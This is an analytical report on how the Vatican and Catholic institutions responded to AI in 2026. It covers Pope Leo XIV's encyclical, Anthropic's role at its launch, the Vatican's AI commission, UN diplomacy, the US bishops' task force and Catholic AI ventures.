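Chris Olah's appearance at the presentation of the encyclical annoyed people who otherwise agreed with the document. Walther questioned how Olah's presence looked. Tangermann, in *Eating and Having Cake*, saw a double standard because the pope wanted to disarm AI but shared the occasion with a man who helps build it. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, replied that of the people in the industry the Vatican could have chosen, Olah was "probably the right person" (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*).

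Anthropic had been talking to Christians before the presentation. In March, Olah helped organise a meeting at the company's San Francisco headquarters, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher from the University of Notre Dame who attended, said afterwards that Anthropic "really cares about educating all communities", including religious ones, about its models. But a company can educate communities about its product without taking instructions from them or changing the product.

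The timing gave the critics some support. Fortune reported that in the week after the presentation Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. A company about to seek public investors benefits from looking trustworthy. But the timing doesn't show that Olah went to Rome to impress investors, and his speech included criticism of his own industry.

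Anthropic's defenders have offered no example of a change in the company's conduct that resulted from appearing with the pope, though its critics have no proof that the appearance had no effect. The best evidence of an effect would be a decision that cost the company money and that it would not have made without the Church. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Leo also wants limits on military AI, but that dispute was already under way when he published the encyclical, so it can't be a result of it. The refusal does suggest that the company sometimes accepts a cost for its principles.

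### A Vatican commission on AI

Leo XIV approved a new Vatican body on AI on 3 May, before he signed the encyclical. In a commentary on the website Catholic Outlook, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro treats the two acts as a single institutional response to AI. He rates that response very highly, which is generous to the new body, at least so far.

The Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence has members from four dicasteries and three pontifical academies. Cardinal Michael Czerny's department coordinates the work for the first year. The founding text, Czerny's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), gives the coordinating department the task of helping members cooperate and exchange information, including on how the Holy See uses AI. It gives the Commission no power to impose rules on other Vatican offices or on dioceses.

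At the first meeting, on 17 June, the members described what each institution was doing and discussed a website and guidelines for the Holy See (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026)). Both were still in preparation almost six months later. "We are just getting started," Czerny said in an interview published on 6 December, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026). He said the group met about once a month, and he now also hoped to propose guidelines for local churches so that administrators, priests and ordinary Catholics would use AI well.

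The wider scope makes sense, because a parish secretary is more likely than a cardinal to paste a family's private details into a chatbot. But AI changes a lot in six months, and many parishes will have formed habits for using it before the advice reaches them.

Czerny was more forceful about governments. In an October interview with the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag, he called stricter rules essential. He found it remarkable that the heads of the big AI companies were themselves warning of the risks, and could think of hardly any precedent except perhaps the warnings of some nuclear physicists (Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*).

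### Diplomacy in New York and Geneva

In June, the Holy See's delegation to the United Nations in New York welcomed a new scientific panel that is to assess the risks and effects of AI, and quoted Leo's admission that new technologies are not yet fully predictable (Holy See Mission to the UN (2026)). This was a sensible use of the encyclical, since a pope must rely on bodies like the panel for evidence of those risks and effects.

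On 7 July, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero told the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that governance does not mean "placing limits on AI as obstacles for their own sake" (de Carvalho, 2026, *Holy See*). He wanted human oversight of every critical choice an automated system makes, and a chain of accountability from the developer to whoever deploys it. He also warned that a few powerful corporations could make AI's harmful effects much worse.

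Vatican City State's delegation added two days later that countries need "solid legal frameworks", independent oversight and rules on who owns data. It did not repeat Francis's call for a binding treaty. Many governments will find frameworks easier to accept than a treaty, partly because the term commits them to very little.

The AI for Good summit began in Geneva on the day of Balestrero's speech. In *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which Cardinal Pietro Parolin signed, Leo told the summit that the encyclical grew out of listening to scientists, officials, parents and teachers, and to troubling accounts of how people might misuse algorithms. The message introduced a video about the encyclical. Balestrero then chaired a discussion with the head of the UN's telecommunication agency, a bishop from the Vatican's culture department, an investor and Paolo Carozza, a law professor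 who co-chairs Meta's Oversight Board.

The Vatican competed with entrepreneurs for the audience's attention. Bryan Johnson, who wants to defeat ageing, gave a keynote called "Don't Die", which is close to the hope that the International Theological Commission had criticised in March. Bill Gross estimated that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs by 2030. He also described a search tool that shares its revenue equally with more than 1,500 publications whose writing AI systems use. The tool applies, on a small scale, Leo's idea that the benefits of data should not go only to the owners of the models.

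The organisers ended the summit by announcing a programme to help countries prepare for AI and a project to check whether AI agents can be trusted. Both fit the Holy See's requests, but nothing in Christus Liberat's account suggests that the Holy See was responsible for either. It did gain a hearing, which is probably the most a state with no AI industry can expect from a single summit.

### Bishops, parishes and Catholic software

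On 16 September, the committee that runs the American bishops' conference met representatives of technology firms and created a task force on human dignity and AI, led by Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley. More than a dozen bishops then went to Congress to ask for "meaningful safety guardrails" and for laws to protect children online (USCCB's *U.S. Bishops' Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

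The conference did not name the firms or describe any promise they made. Asking for guardrails is also easier than writing them into law, since legislators who agree on the need for guardrails may disagree about what a bill should require. The bishops may have more success with protecting children online because that aim is narrower.

Education has been a theme of Church statements since Leo's first message on AI and children. Czerny has said that young people need formation in intellectual humility and love of truth (Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age*). Black Roberts was blunter, advising Catholics and others to practise daily the skills that AI makes easy and not to use it to write.

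Other Catholics are building AI. The head of one Catholic AI company said in November that the technology could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history", though he also saw problems (Shiner, 2026, in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). A chatbot that answers questions about doctrine could reach people who would never call a priest. It could also encourage people to seek religious guidance from a machine without ever joining a community, a habit that worried the International Theological Commission. Parish guidelines will have to address both possibilities, and a rule that the software should direct people to a parish would be a reasonable start.

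### Leo XIV after the encyclical

Leo continued to address AI for the rest of the year. In September he asked a conference in Rome to ensure that innovation serves human dignity and the common good (The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*). He also gave AI scientists five considerations to guide the technology's development (Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

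On 2 December Pope Leo met winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, who were in Rome for a summit on nuclear weapons, the climate and AI. He encouraged them to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace" (OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026)).

His guests were more alarmed than he was. The day before, Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, had called AI an existential threat alongside nuclear weapons and climate change, and cited experts who put the risk that it destroys humanity as high as 20 per cent. That figure is a judgment, since nobody can measure such a risk, and other experts put it far lower. Gerson more specifically feared that nuclear powers could miscalculate as they bring AI into their military operations. He described *Magnifica humanitas* as "perhaps the most valuable warning" available, although Leo had written much more in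 it about domination and injustice than about extinction.
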